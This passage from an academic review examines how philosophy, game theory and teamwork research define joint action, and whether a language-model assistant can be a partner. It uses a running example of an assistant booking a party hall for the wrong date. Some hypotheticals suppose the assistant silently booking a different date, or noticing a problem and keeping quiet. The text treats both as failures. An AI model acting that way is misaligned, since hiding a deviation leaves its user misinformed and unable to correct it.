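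Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026) reach a similar conclusion for different reasons in *Incorporating Machine-Others*. They work in the enactive tradition, which treats thinking as something living beings do as they keep themselves going and deal with one another. They argue that making sense of things together, strictly speaking, requires at least two autonomous participants. Language models aren't autonomous in the enactive sense, because they depend on people to keep them running and the standards that shaped them in training came from outside. They produce text structured as if it had a purpose, without having purposes of their own.

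Even so, Cuffari and her colleagues place most conversations with language models closer to human interaction than to ordinary tool use. They distinguish "doing-with", such as writing a text with a model and working out the wording along the way, from "doing-for", such as telling it to find the best computer monitor. They say both lack friction. A friend who hears about the same problem for the eleventh time may get tired or start to worry, whereas a chatbot can keep the same tone indefinitely.

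### Creatures with very little in mind

In *Towards a Blueprint for a Social Animal*, Butterfill and Pacherie (2020) imagine a creature with hardly any social abilities, ask what it could do with others, and then add abilities one at a time. Their first creature, Alphonso, can tell what another's action is aimed at but doesn't know that anyone has beliefs or intentions.

Butterfill and Pacherie discuss a case in which Alphonso finds one of his kin pushing a boulder that blocks the path, and joins in. At first they both push as hard as they can and the boulder barely moves, but they gradually fall into a rhythm and rock it until it gives way. Butterfill and Pacherie call moving the boulder the pair's joint goal, even if neither thinks of it as shared, because their pushes are coordinated in a way that makes the boulder more likely to move.

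It is harder when there are two trees full of jackfruit and picking from either takes several individuals. Alphonso chooses one and starts, as if the others were coming to help. This shows them his goal and makes them more likely to join in. If nobody comes, he tries something else.

Hunting a large pig would be dangerous without knowing that everyone was taking part and that everyone knew it. Alphonso uses a substitute for this knowledge. If the pig is so noisy that everyone nearby must have heard it, he can count on the others. If it is quiet, he can check that a companion has a clear view of both him and the pig. This doesn't work when two pigs turn up and neither is more noticeable, but his descendants learn to call or point at one of them.

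Butterfill and Pacherie claim only that minds like these are possible. But if they are right, creatures can coordinate on a joint goal without common knowledge and without intentions about each other's intentions.

Some real animals seem to do something similar. Downes, Forber and Shepherd (2025), in *Cooperation, Cognition, and the Elusive Role of Joint Agency*, compare how wolves in Yellowstone National Park hunt elk and bison. With elk, a pack's chance of success stops rising at four wolves, and in larger groups some hold back and let the others do the work. Each wolf may simply join in when doing so benefits it. Bison are more dangerous, and researchers observing the hunts never saw a lone wolf bring one down. The chance of success keeps rising up to eleven wolves, and the wolves adjust their positions to one another. Bottlenose dolphins off the Florida Keys divide the work. One whistles,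 then drives fish towards a line of waiting dolphins.

Downes and his colleagues conclude that the abilities behind joint action developed gradually and in different combinations, so no single line separates creatures capable of it from the rest. They also recognise that an account requiring only the right pattern of behaviour would be too broad, because it would include bacteria, which can solve some cooperation problems. They suggest looking for signs of real interaction, such as keeping track of one's partners, adapting to them and communicating.

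A chat model might show all three signs. But Downes and his colleagues are explaining evolution. They expect to find partial forms of joint action in wolves because animals acquired these abilities step by step, and language models have no such history. The argument is a good reason to doubt that joint action is all or nothing, but it is little help in judging where a model would fall on the scale.

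### Degrees of acting together

*Joint Action Without Joint Intention (or Goal)*, a 2026 talk, proposes an account of joint action that doesn't require even a joint goal. Two agents act together if each plays a part in the activity and helps, or is disposed to help, the other's part in enough ways. The help must not be meant only to further the helper's own part. When two people paint a house, for instance, one might let the other use some of his paint, stay out of her way and tell her about a spot she has missed.

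Cooperation then comes in degrees. An action is more cooperative when the partners give more kinds of help or give it more thoroughly, and it counts as joint once the help is varied enough or thorough enough.

A chat model would do well on the number of kinds of help it can give: it can divide up the work, point out mistakes and supply something Ruth has forgotten. Ruth also helps the model by giving it the guest list. But on this account, acting together also rules out treating one's partner *merely* as a means, and many users treat a chat model that way. If the party planning isn't joint, the reason may be Ruth's attitude as much as anything the model lacks.

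Ludwig raises a similar problem in his chapter of *Minimal Cooperation and Shared Agency* (2020). He starts with full cooperation, which he takes to involve a shared intention, no conflicting aims, willingness to help and full effort. He then removes as many of these features as he can while still leaving a case of cooperation. Chess players have conflicting aims but still cooperate in playing chess. Factory workers on a go-slow hold back their effort but have not stopped cooperating with management altogether. He even allows that people can cooperate under threat.

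Ludwig still requires a shared intention. Each partner must intend to contribute to their doing something together according to a plan they share. He says Searle's two cooks aren't cooperating if each treats the other like a machine that happens to pour or stir, even when both know it.

With an actual machine, that attitude could be accurate. Ludwig's account therefore leaves open whether Ruth's model intends to contribute to a shared plan, and whether she regards it as something that does. He keeps the condition that is hardest to establish for a machine, although he discards so many others that his chapter can be mistaken for support for AI partners.

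### Thermostats and toddlers

A weak account may count far too many things as joint action. If any two things that help to produce the same result were acting together, Ruth and the thermostat would be jointly warming the hall. But suppose she opens a window because her guests are too hot. The thermostat detects the drop in temperature and turns the heating up. It responds only to the temperature, not to what Ruth is trying to do, so it lacks even Alphonso's one social ability.

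A search engine is a harder case because it works out from a few words what someone is looking for, which is a crude way of tracking a goal, and its results help. On a graded account, it might be very slightly cooperative. This would be harmless as long as nobody concluded that the search engine was a partner, but the threshold of "enough" kinds of help is vague. Yao treats a search query as pure tool use because the user decides what to do at every step.

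Katherine Ritchie, writing in the same volume as Ludwig, argues that people can cooperate by playing their roles in an organisation even if, like some spies, they don't know the common goal. *Cooperation* also uses people in organisational roles as a counterexample to the claim that cooperation always requires shared intentions. Ritchie requires that the roles bring norms and obligations with them, so that the parts of a car engine don't count as cooperating. A company could give an AI agent the role of checking invoices, but it would still be unclear whether the obligations applied to the agent or only to the people who run it.

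Strict accounts have the opposite problem. According to the philosopher Donald Davidson, a creature can intend something only if it has a web of beliefs that fit together. To intend to pour coffee, a person must believe that coffee is a liquid, that liquids pour, and so on. Strasser and Wilby object that infants and some animals seem to take part in joint actions without such a web. They also point out that if having intentions were all or nothing, every child would have to go from having none to having a complete set at once.

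Ludwig thinks small children may be able to meet the conditions of his account, since it does not require common knowledge. If some children are too young even to have the idea of an intention, he would say that they show an early form of cooperation that develops into the adult kind. This seems reasonable for a two-year-old, but it is less clear what a chat model would be developing toward.

Toddlers show that joint action does not require a sophisticated mind, but this supports the case for machines less than it may seem to. Accounts designed for toddlers and animals don't require language, explicit planning or beliefs about beliefs, but they do require simpler things, such as wanting a tower to stay up and noticing that someone else is building it. A chat model has almost the reverse profile. It can describe a plan in detail and explain that coffee is a liquid, so it might do better than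 a toddler on Davidson's test, although Strasser and Wilby assumed that artificial systems would fail it. But it is unclear whether the model wants anything. A dog can't explain the game of fetch, but there is less reason to doubt that it wants something when it brings back a ball so that someone will throw it again.

The enactive view handles toddlers and dogs better than Davidson's does. They are living beings with needs of their own, so the enactive view can include them while excluding language models. Its defenders still have to explain why a partner in planning a party must also be something that keeps itself alive.

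### A junior partner

Anna Strasser has argued that philosophers need a category between using a tool and acting with a person. In *From tools to social agents*, she looked for the minimum an artificial partner would need to act and coordinate with a human. The conditions can differ for the two partners, because one may be able to do much more than the other.

Strasser and Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Quasi-Sociality*, consider whether conversations with language models are neither tool use nor proper social interaction, and whether future models might be junior participants in asymmetric joint actions. For example, most people would say that a parent and a small child baked a cake together, even if the child only stirred while the parent read the recipe, watched the oven and took responsibility for the result.

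Franda and Sansò, in *Artificial interactive systems as non-social agents*, accept this picture for children and animals but not for machines. Children and animals have emotions, which help them connect with others even when their understanding is limited. Artificial systems lack both emotions and an adult's understanding. Franda and Sansò suggest calling them non-social agents, meaning that they can act with a purpose but can't enter into genuine social relations. Their examples include automated stock-trading systems.

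This is a good objection to comparing a model to a child. The child who stirs the batter is delighted with the cake, which is part of why it seems right to say that she made it with her father. But joint action may not always need such a connection. Two removal men who feel nothing for each other can carry a piano upstairs together. If a purpose and enough responsiveness are sufficient for that, a non-social agent might also be able to take part in joint action.

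Strasser and Wilby try to explain how people should think about such a partner. They begin with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between ways of predicting what something will do. When we take the design stance, we assume a thing will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. When we take the intentional stance, we treat it as having beliefs and desires, as when a player expects a chess computer to protect its queen.

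They argue that the design stance attributes too little to some systems, which respond rationally to what happens within the area they were built for. They think the intentional stance attributes too much, because it stops working outside that area and may lead people to treat the system as morally responsible. They propose an "AI-stance" between the two for systems that are interacting with people. People who adopt it treat the system as a minimal agent that takes part in the action, but divide moral responsibility unequally.

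The point about limited areas is less convincing now. It applies to a chess program, which can't help plan a party, but by late 2026 a single model can plan a party, write software and prove theorems. The moral worry remains, though it may not require a new stance. People explain a dog's behaviour by what it wants without holding it responsible as they would a person, and Dennett himself discusses moral responsibility separately from the intentional stance.

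Strasser and Wilby also claim too much when they say that rejecting Davidson's and Searle's arguments leaves us with the default assumption that some artificial systems can take part in joint action. If both arguments fail, the question is open, and someone still has to show that a particular system meets a particular set of conditions. What models represent about the people they work with is part of the evidence needed to show this.

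### Ability, experience and responsibility

Someone who calls an AI system a teammate may be talking about what it can do, how people experience it, or what responsibility it should bear. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

People can experience something as a partner even when it has almost none of the relevant abilities. Cuffari and her colleagues mention users of automated insulin pumps who speak on behalf of the device, although it looks nothing like a person or an animal. Conversely, visitors to a factory may see a human-robot team where the woman on the line feels that she is just working next to a machine.

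A person's sense of her own part in an action is unreliable too. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) reports two studies of people who tell a computer to do something for them, and treats this as a kind of joint action. The researchers describe the sense of agency as malleable and often fragile. They recommend that designers get people to stop and judge who is responsible rather than rely on that feeling.

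*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that people shift responsibility onto the human member of an AI-human team because they see the AI as less autonomous. The researchers attribute this to expectations about how organisations use AI and what role it has. They found that beliefs about the AI's mental abilities did not explain the effect.

Who should be responsible is a further question. *Cognitive Work Analysis and Allocation of Responsibility (AoR) in AI Systems* (2026) firmly holds that nobody can give responsibility to the AI system, so organisations have to design human oversight into the way they use it. A California law stops developers and users from defending themselves simply by saying that the AI acted autonomously. Both positions can hold even if AI systems are very capable, since a capable agent still has no money of its own to pay Heyneman's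 sponsors.

Yao proposes that courts read the log of an interaction to find where the agent left the task the user had authorised. The proposal borrows from the rules for contractors, professional advisers, and employees who pursue their own business instead of their employer's. Yao can therefore use the law of human working relationships to decide who pays, while denying that the agent was ever a real partner.

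## How game theory, multi-agent AI and teamwork research define cooperation

Building a cooperative machine requires a definition of cooperation precise enough to program or test. Game theorists, AI researchers and people who study teams have proposed several. Some start from what each party stands to gain or the plan the parties share, and others from what a machine must find out about the person it serves or what keeps a team working together.

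A mistaken instruction shows the differences. Suppose Ruth is planning a party for Tom and has told her assistant, a language model that can make bookings, that he is on holiday until the 16th. She means to book the hall for the 21st but writes, "Book the hall for Saturday the 14th." The assistant books the 14th as instructed and pays a non-refundable £120 for a day when Tom can't attend.

### Payoffs

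In game theory, a game is any situation in which each party's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one party. Suppose Ann and Bob want to play a duet, and each has to choose whether to learn a jig or a waltz. Both prefer the jig, but they can't play the duet if they learn different tunes. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

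| | Bob learns the jig | Bob learns the waltz |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann learns the jig** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann learns the waltz** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a common-interest game, because whatever is better for one player is better for the other. Ann and Bob can still end up with different tunes if they don't talk, but neither has a reason to mislead the other.

A hall needs cleaning after a party, and two people can each stay to do it. Each one who stays earns both of them 2 points but loses 3 points in effort.

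| | Bob cleans | Bob goes home |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cleans** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Ann goes home** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Bob cleans, Ann gets 2 by going home and 1 by staying to clean. If Bob goes home, she gets 0 by going home too and −1 by staying. She does better by going home whatever Bob does, and the same is true of him. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because if each acts in their own interest, both get 0, although each would get 1 if they cleaned together. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes the version for larger groups, the public-goods game, in which everyone shares the return and each person is tempted to contribute too little.

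*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines cooperation by its effect on such payoffs. Agents cooperate when they find ways to improve their joint welfare, or more exactly, when they take a set of actions that benefits them all and they could have ended up with something worse. Both of Ann and Bob's games offer this opportunity, but a game of pure conflict, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, does not. Chess is the usual example of pure conflict, though Ludwig would say the players still cooperate in playing it.

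Pure conflict is rare. If two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the vast majority contain some common interest. With three players, two can usually cooperate against the other. Dafoe and his colleagues thought AI research had neglected these opportunities to cooperate. Roughly 10–15% of machine learning papers' citations to multi-agent work were to studies of conflict, compared with 2% in economics.

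This definition does not mention intentions. Searle's business graduates, who each pursue wealth because they believe it helps humanity, would count as cooperating if Adam Smith was right that self-interest benefits society.

Evolutionary theorists define cooperation more narrowly, as bearing a cost that allows someone else to benefit. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) adopts this definition as part of its account. Cleaning the hall counts as cooperation in this sense, but learning the jig does not if Ann enjoys it. The definition is hard to apply to a chat model, because the company pays for the computing and it is unclear whether the model bears any cost in giving a longer or more careful answer.

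### What makes cooperation difficult

Dafoe and his colleagues identify four capabilities that help agents cooperate, and use small games to show what each is for.

*Understanding* includes knowing what the other party wants. For example, one researcher may be happy to work on either of two problems as long as a colleague joins in, while the colleague strongly prefers one of them. If the first researcher doesn't know which, they may end up working on different problems, which would leave both worse off.

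*Communication* helps when understanding is not enough. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 1 point each if they hunt a stag together. A hunter who goes after the stag alone loses 1.2, and one who hunts hares gets 0 whatever the other does. Each knows that both prefer to hunt the stag together, but trying is worthwhile only if the other is more than about 55% likely to join in. Saying "stag" solves the problem, because a hunter who is believed does best by hunting it.

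*Commitment* matters when talk is not credible. A driver waiting for a parking space might let the cars behind go past if their drivers could commit to not taking the space. Likewise, Ann could escape the prisoner's dilemma if she could bind herself to clean if and only if Bob does.

*Institutions* are the rules and norms that structure what people do, such as driving on one side of the road, contracts and governments. They can also change the game, for instance by linking one round to the next. If Ann and Bob help at a party every month and don't know which will be the last, each can clean the first time and then do whatever the other did the time before. This strategy, called tit-for-tat, gives both a reason to keep cleaning.

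Greater capability, such as reasoning further ahead, does not always increase cooperation. Suppose Ann and Bob know there will be exactly ten parties. At the tenth, neither can benefit from goodwill later, so both go home without cleaning. Cleaning at the ninth therefore can't persuade the other to clean at the tenth, and the same reasoning applies back to the first party. Two people who don't reason this far ahead may keep cleaning and both end up better off.

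*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) measures how far individual and collective interests diverge by the share of their rewards that players would have to exchange to align the two. It applies this method to three simulated environments with shared resources or public goods. In the cleaning game, the share is a third. If Ann and Bob each pass a third of their payoff to the other, Ann gets 1 by leaving Bob to clean alone (two thirds of her 2, minus a third of his loss of 1). She also gets 1 by helping, so she no longer gains anything by leaving.

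### Compared with what?

A group can get a good outcome for reasons unrelated to anyone's cooperativeness. In *Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning*, Princeton researchers Barnett, Wantlin and Adams (2026) therefore compare what an agent did with a baseline, which is the outcome a self-interested agent would have brought about in similar circumstances, given how the others behave and within a chosen range of time and space. They can calculate this baseline by turning the game into a decision problem for one agent. They tested the measure on social dilemmas and on simulated predators and prey.

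A simple comparison like this works well for the cleaning example. If Bob cleans, a selfish Ann goes home and leaves him with −1. If Ann stays, he gets 1, so she leaves him 2 points better off than a selfish person would.

In the duet, if Bob is learning the jig, a selfish Ann learns it too, so the difference is zero. By this standard, playing a duet well need not be cooperative, although Clark and Brennan treated it as a model of people working together. The comparison is useful for finding sacrifice or restraint, but it may miss people who work together closely because they want the same thing.

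Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg use a related comparison in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making* to explain when people judge that one person helped another. They think these judgments depend on what the person intended and what difference the action made. Someone can intend to help but make no difference, or get in the way.

### One principal or several

Dafoe and his colleagues also distinguish two coordination problems. In "vertical" coordination, a machine serves a principal, the person whose wishes take priority. The difficulty is giving the machine goals that match the person's intentions. If that succeeds, the two have purely common interests, which is only an edge case for a general theory of cooperation. In "horizontal" coordination, the wishes of several principals count, and bargaining, trust and commitment become central.

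Ruth and her assistant are in a vertical relationship. If the assistant negotiates the price of the hall with the owner's AI agent, the problem becomes horizontal, because Ruth wants a low price and the owner wants a high one. An assistant could be very good at one kind of problem and poor at the other. For example, it might represent Ruth perfectly but still lose a deal that would have suited both her and the owner.

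How to describe the wrong booking depends on the assistant's payoffs. If its payoff is simply Ruth's, the two were playing a common-interest game and failed for lack of understanding. If its payoff comes from following instructions, it did very well while Ruth lost £120, and their interests differed from the start. In a simulation, the researchers write the payoffs down, but nobody can look them up for a chat model, since the rewards used in training shaped the model but are not necessarily its current goals. Not knowing the payoffs also makes it hard to say what a "self-interested" version of the assistant would have done.

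The judgement also depends on the baseline. Without the assistant, Ruth might have typed the 14th into the hall's booking form herself, in which case the assistant's obedience made things neither better nor worse.

### A duty to tell one's partner

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) defines acting together in terms of the partners' beliefs and goals. In its main example, a convoy, Ann drives ahead to lead Bob home until he recognises the way. Each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and both know this. On Tuomela and Miller's account, that would be enough for Ann and Bob to be acting together.

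Levesque and his colleagues think such a convoy would fall apart. Ann may realise that she doesn't know where Bob lives. She then has to give up the goal of leading him there, and nothing in the agreement stops her from speeding away. Or Bob may recognise his road and pull over to enjoy the view. In each case, one of them gives up the goal after learning something the other doesn't know.

The possibility of such failures makes the convoy fragile even if none occurs. If Bob stops with engine trouble, Ann could conclude that he knows the way and drive on. Even if she would wait, Bob may not be sure of that, so he may be afraid to stop. This can happen even when both have good intentions throughout.

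To repair this, Levesque and his colleagues first define a goal held by one person. Someone has a *persistent goal* if she believes it has not yet been achieved, wants it to be, and keeps wanting it until she believes it has been achieved or never will be. She can also give it up if her reason for it disappears.

It is tempting to treat a pair as one big person and replace "believes" with "they mutually believe". But suppose Ann alone discovers that the goal is hopeless. She can't go on wanting what she thinks impossible, and yet the two of them don't mutually believe that it is impossible. The definition would require her to keep a goal she has had to drop. Levesque and his colleagues therefore require something less of each partner, a *weak goal*. A partner has one if any of these is true:

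- she does not believe the goal has been achieved, and wants it to be;
- she believes it has been achieved, and wants both partners to know this;
- she believes it is impossible, and wants both partners to know this.

Two people are then jointly committed to a goal if they mutually believe three things: that it has not yet been met, that both want it, and that each will keep at least the weak goal until both know that the original goal has been met, cannot be met or no longer has a point. A *joint intention* is a joint commitment to do something together while believing throughout that they are doing it.

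The duty to tell one's partner follows directly. If Bob recognises his road, he replaces his goal of getting home with Ann's help with the goal of letting her know, perhaps by flashing his lights. This duty also explains why contracts usually specify something to deliver, since the other party needs to be able to tell that the work is done, and why people use small signals as they work, such as "ready" and "uh-huh", which keep them both sure that the activity is still going on.

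In *Teamwork* (1991), Cohen and Levesque write that this effort lets partners share work in a way that withstands certain failures and misunderstandings. For example, Ann can keep driving without checking her mirror every second because she can count on Bob to signal.

Under this definition, partners have no joint commitment if either suspects the other's goals, or merely believes that the other is suspicious. Levesque and his colleagues accept this and apply it to international treaties. They also assume, for simplicity, that partners can always communicate eventually. This excludes the saboteurs who agree to have no contact, though they seem to act together.

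Suppose Ruth and the assistant share the goal of a party that Tom attends. If the assistant concluded that this was impossible on the 14th and booked the hall without telling Ruth, it failed in the duty that makes a commitment joint. But it may never have connected the date with Tom's holiday, although both were in the conversation, in which case it had nothing to report. Levesque and his colleagues require partners to share what they learn about the goal, but say much less about how hard they must try to learn it.

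### Wanting one's partner to succeed

*Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) comes closer to requiring the assistant to look. Its SharedPlans model describes the mental states of people who plan something together. They must agree on a recipe, a way of doing the whole thing, though it may still be incomplete. Each must intend that the group's action gets done and that the others succeed at their parts. They also need a plan for each part, whether one person or several will do it.

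Kate and Dan are making dinner. Kate will make the starter, Dan will make a lasagne, and they will make the dessert together. Kate doesn't need to know how Dan makes lasagne, but she mustn't plan to use the only large pan while he needs it. If she sees a clash coming, she should tell him. But they must both know the details of how they will make the dessert. At any moment, much of the plan may be undecided. For example, Kate may have decided to make mushroom puffs without having a recipe for them.

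An earlier version of the theory, by Grosz and Candace Sidner, left out a person's commitment to the success of a partner's actions. Grosz and Kraus had to add a kind of intention for this, because Kate can't intend *to* make Dan's lasagne, but she can intend *that* he make it successfully, which gives her a reason to leave him the pan. This is close to Bratman's point about helping, and Grosz and Kraus designed their model to have the features he requires.

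They also allow people to contract out part of a plan. Kate can have a garage change the oil as part of servicing her car, and she and Dan can hire someone to redo the floors while they renovate their house. The floor contractor can do excellent work without caring how the kitchen turns out.

Ruth's one-sentence instruction could have set up either a contract or a shared plan. If she contracted out the booking, the assistant did the job she gave it. If the party was their shared plan, the assistant should also have intended her part to succeed, including her choice of date, which would have meant checking the date against Tom's holiday. A user who expects a partner may be disappointed by an assistant that acts as a contractor, even if it has done nothing wrong.

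Grosz and Kraus meant their model as a specification for agent designers. They warned that designers must build in the ability to collaborate from the start because it can't be added later. Developers of chat models seem to have ignored this warning, since they first train a model to continue text and then shape it into an assistant. But much of the training text records people working together, so it is unclear whether the warning applies.

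### When only one party knows the goal

In an assistance game, a person and a machine share a goal, but only the person knows what it is. The machine has to infer the goal from what the person does, and the person may act in ways that make this easier. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced this framework, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in 2016.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives a formal definition of cooperation. A person and a robot take turns acting, and the parameter θ (theta) stands for the person's objective. The robot starts with probabilities for the possible values of θ, and both parties know these probabilities. The robot updates them each time the person acts. Because the two have the same reward, the robot does best by serving the person's objective, even though it is unsure what that objective is.

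The person's best action depends on what the robot already believes, and what the robot should learn from that action depends on what the person would have done otherwise. For example, if Ruth always adds "yes, really" when she means to choose an unusual date such as the 14th, a request without those words suggests a mistake. Their absence means very little if she never double-checks anything.

In Ruth's case, θ is the date she wants. Suppose the assistant has read about Tom's holiday and thinks there is a 70% chance that she means the 21st and a 30% chance that she means the 14th. Booking the wrong date costs £120. Asking her costs £6 in time and annoyance. Assume for now that she answers correctly.

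| What the assistant does | Chance of the wrong date | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Books the 14th, as instructed | 70% | £84 |
| Books the 21st, its best guess | 30% | £36 |
| Asks, then books what she says | 0% | £6 |

Asking is by far the best option. In general, the assistant should ask when the chance that its best guess is wrong, multiplied by the cost of being wrong, exceeds the cost of asking. Here asking costs £6, which is 5% of the £120 cost of a wrong guess, so the assistant should ask unless it is at least 95% sure.

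Whether the assistant should ask depends on how much a wrong guess would cost. If the hall charged only £10 to move a booking, the best guess would have an expected cost of £3, and the assistant should book the 21st without asking. It should still tell her which date it chose so that she can correct it if it's wrong.

People also answer wrongly, perhaps because they reply "yes, as I said" without reading the question. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) includes such errors in a test where a model must either name the cause of a robot's failure or ask a question first. A script plays the person and answers with only 80% reliability, because perfect answers would have made asking look better than it is. If Ruth were equally unreliable, asking would cost £6 plus a 20% chance of losing £120, an expected total of £30, which is barely better than guessing.

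In another version of that test, the model can also consult an instrument for a small fee. For Ruth's assistant, the instrument might be her calendar. If checking it were free and made the assistant 97% sure of the date, the expected cost would be £3.60, so the assistant should check the calendar rather than interrupt Ruth.

*PACT* (2026), a study of robots that ask people questions, uses a simpler score, which divides the number of steps on which the robot helped correctly by the total number of steps plus questions. A robot that gets eight out of ten steps right without asking scores 0.8. One that gets all ten right by asking four questions scores 10/14, or about 0.71. The score discourages excessive questions, but it gives every mistake the same weight. The first robot would still score higher if one of its two mistakes was the hall and answering all four questions would have taken Ruth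 a minute.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts assistance games to language-model assistants. It describes the user's possible intents in ordinary language and lets either party end the exchange. Once the designers fix a model of the user's behavior, the game becomes a problem for the assistant alone, whose solution gives the best possible help to a user who behaves that way.

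That last condition matters a lot. If the assistant assumes that Ruth always means exactly what she writes, it puts the chance of the 14th at 100%, and its best action is to obey. An assistance game does not by itself prevent literal-mindedness, because the user model can cause it. *Rational Clarification* allows for this by testing its assistant on simulated users who differ from the ones the assistant expects.

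The framework also assumes that the person and the machine share a goal, which is the hardest thing to establish about a chat model. In the game, this is true by definition because the machine's reward is the person's reward, but training doesn't guarantee it for a real assistant. The calculation can show whether asking would have been the right move, but an assistant that makes the right moves may still not share Ruth's goal.

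### What keeps a team working

Researchers who study how people work with complicated machines have a more practical interest in cooperation. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) extended Clark's work on conversation to relay races, traffic, football coaching and surgery. They say people in a joint activity must intend to work together and must depend on what the others do. By this definition, two researchers who write separate halves of a paper and then combine them are working in parallel rather than jointly.

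They then list what such an activity needs, including common ground. For example, an anaesthetist returns to the operating theatre, looks at the monitors and remarks, "Nice and tachycardic", meaning that the patient's heart is racing. His junior replies that this is better than "nice and bradycardic". From this, the senior doctor learns that the heart had slowed dangerously and that the junior's treatment had overshot, so the two can start looking for the cause.

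The partners also need *interpredictability*, meaning each can predict the others well enough and tries to be predictable. In a relay, for example, the next runner has to start before the baton arrives, and she may start more slowly if the incoming runner looks tired. Finally, the partners need *directability*, the ability to change what a partner is doing when conditions change.

Klein and his colleagues say teamwork depends on a usually unspoken agreement, which they call the Basic Compact. The partners agree to put some of their own short-term goals aside, to repair common ground when it fails, and to tell each other before they drop out. In their convoy example, Alice has to drive more slowly than she would like and avoid a clever short cut, because Bob is following her.

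Klein and his colleagues disagree with Levesque and his colleagues about ordinary traffic. For Levesque, drivers on the same road are the standard example of people who are *not* acting together. Klein and his colleagues say that drivers have a Basic Compact to follow the rules, although each only wants a safe journey. They don't think a common goal is always necessary, as long as people adjust their separate goals enough to work with one another. They therefore use the word "joint" more loosely than most of the philosophy does.

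Researchers applied the idea to machines by listing requirements for designers. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, thought it fundamental that people can see what a machine is doing and will do next, and that they can redirect it easily. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, added that machines should, among other things, negotiate goals, help manage people's attention and limit the effort that coordination takes.

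A machine can be dangerous when it compensates for a problem without alerting people. If ice builds up on one wing of a plane, for example, the autopilot can compensate for it, and the crew may learn of the problem only when the autopilot reaches its limits and they suddenly have to take over. An alarm at a fixed threshold tends to go off too early or too late, so the designer has to find a way for the machine to show that it is having trouble before it fails.

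The demands can conflict. A machine that adapts to its user may become harder to predict, which may make the user less willing to adapt to it. In 2004, Klein, Woods and their colleagues believed that no existing automation could fully enter the kind of Basic Compact people have with each other. They thought future agents might join a team as a small child or a novice does, taking language too literally and missing nuances. That part of the prediction is out of date, because chat models now handle language far better than the agents they had in mind. But fluent agents still need to accept the team's goals and say when they can't do their part.

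By these standards, the assistant that books the 14th is predictable, and Ruth can direct it with a single sentence. But it doesn't repair their common ground. She believes she asked for a date when Tom is home, while the record implies she didn't. Directability is also meant to be mutual in a joint activity, and an assistant that only obeys never redirects Ruth.

An assistant that booked the 21st without telling Ruth would get a higher payoff, and might be following the best strategy in an assistance game. But Ruth would still think the party is on the 14th. If she tells thirty guests so before she sees the confirmation, the assistant has behaved much like the autopilot with ice on the wing. Joint activity theory explains the problem better than a payoff table, which records only the booking.

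Attig and her colleagues turned parts of this theory into questionnaires. In one, people rate how cooperative an AI partner seemed, based on qualities such as reliability, openness about its intentions and knowledge of its own limits. In another, they report whether they had a sense of being a team, including whether they contributed something themselves. In three studies with 409 people, who played a card game, used a language model or worked with a decision-support system, the answers distinguished better partners from worse ones. The questionnaires measure how a partner comes across, so a person might rate an obedient assistant highly until she learns how its work turned out.

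### Five conditions

Five conditions recur in these definitions and in the philosophical ones, though nobody requires all of them in the same form:

- **Shared goal:** the parties aim at the same result.
- **Mutual responsiveness:** each adjusts to what the other does.
- **Mutual support:** each is willing to help the other with their part.
- **Common ground:** they know the relevant facts, and know that they both know them.
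- **Commitment:** each will keep going, or at least will not drop out without a word.

The conditions are partly independent. The obedient assistant responded to Ruth without supporting her choice of date, and Searle's graduates may serve a common purpose while ignoring one another. A machine could therefore meet some conditions but not others, and whether it cooperates would depend on which definition one accepts.

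The table simplifies some definitions. Bratman's row lists conditions he considers sufficient for cooperation, some of which may not be necessary. The entry is "no" where a theorist expects something to help cooperation but doesn't include it in the definition. For example, Dafoe and his colleagues think that communication requires common ground, but under their definition, people who improve their joint welfare without communicating are still cooperating.

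| Account | Shared goal | Mutual responsiveness | Mutual support | Common ground | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bratman | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it costs little | Yes | Intentions that depend on each other, but no obligation |
| Gilbert | Yes | Not as a separate condition | Not as a separate condition | Yes | Yes, and neither can cancel it alone |
| Ludwig | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Tomasello | Yes | Yes | Ideally | Yes | Yes |
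| Butterfill and Pacherie's simplest creature | Yes, though it need not think of the goal as shared | Yes | No | No | No |
| Dafoe and colleagues | No, some common interest is enough | No | No | No | No |
| Barnett and colleagues | No | No | No, but the result must differ from what self-interest would bring | No | No |
| Levesque and colleagues | Yes | Yes, at least to news about the goal | Partly: no one may knowingly make the other's part impossible | Yes | Yes, until both know the goal is met, hopeless or pointless |
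| Grosz and Kraus | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assistance games | Yes, but only the person knows what it is | Yes, if both play well | From machine to person | Partly: both know the machine's starting beliefs | No |
| Klein and colleagues | No, compatible goals are enough | Yes | Yes, in keeping the work coordinated | Yes | Yes, including notice before leaving |

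## Experiments in which models work with other models

When Ruth's assistant booked the hall for a day when Tom was away, nobody could tell from the booking whether it had missed the clash or noticed it and kept quiet. Experimenters can find out much more by putting a second model in Ruth's place, because they can control what each partner knows and stands to gain, give the same problem to one model working alone, and repeat the experiment hundreds of times.

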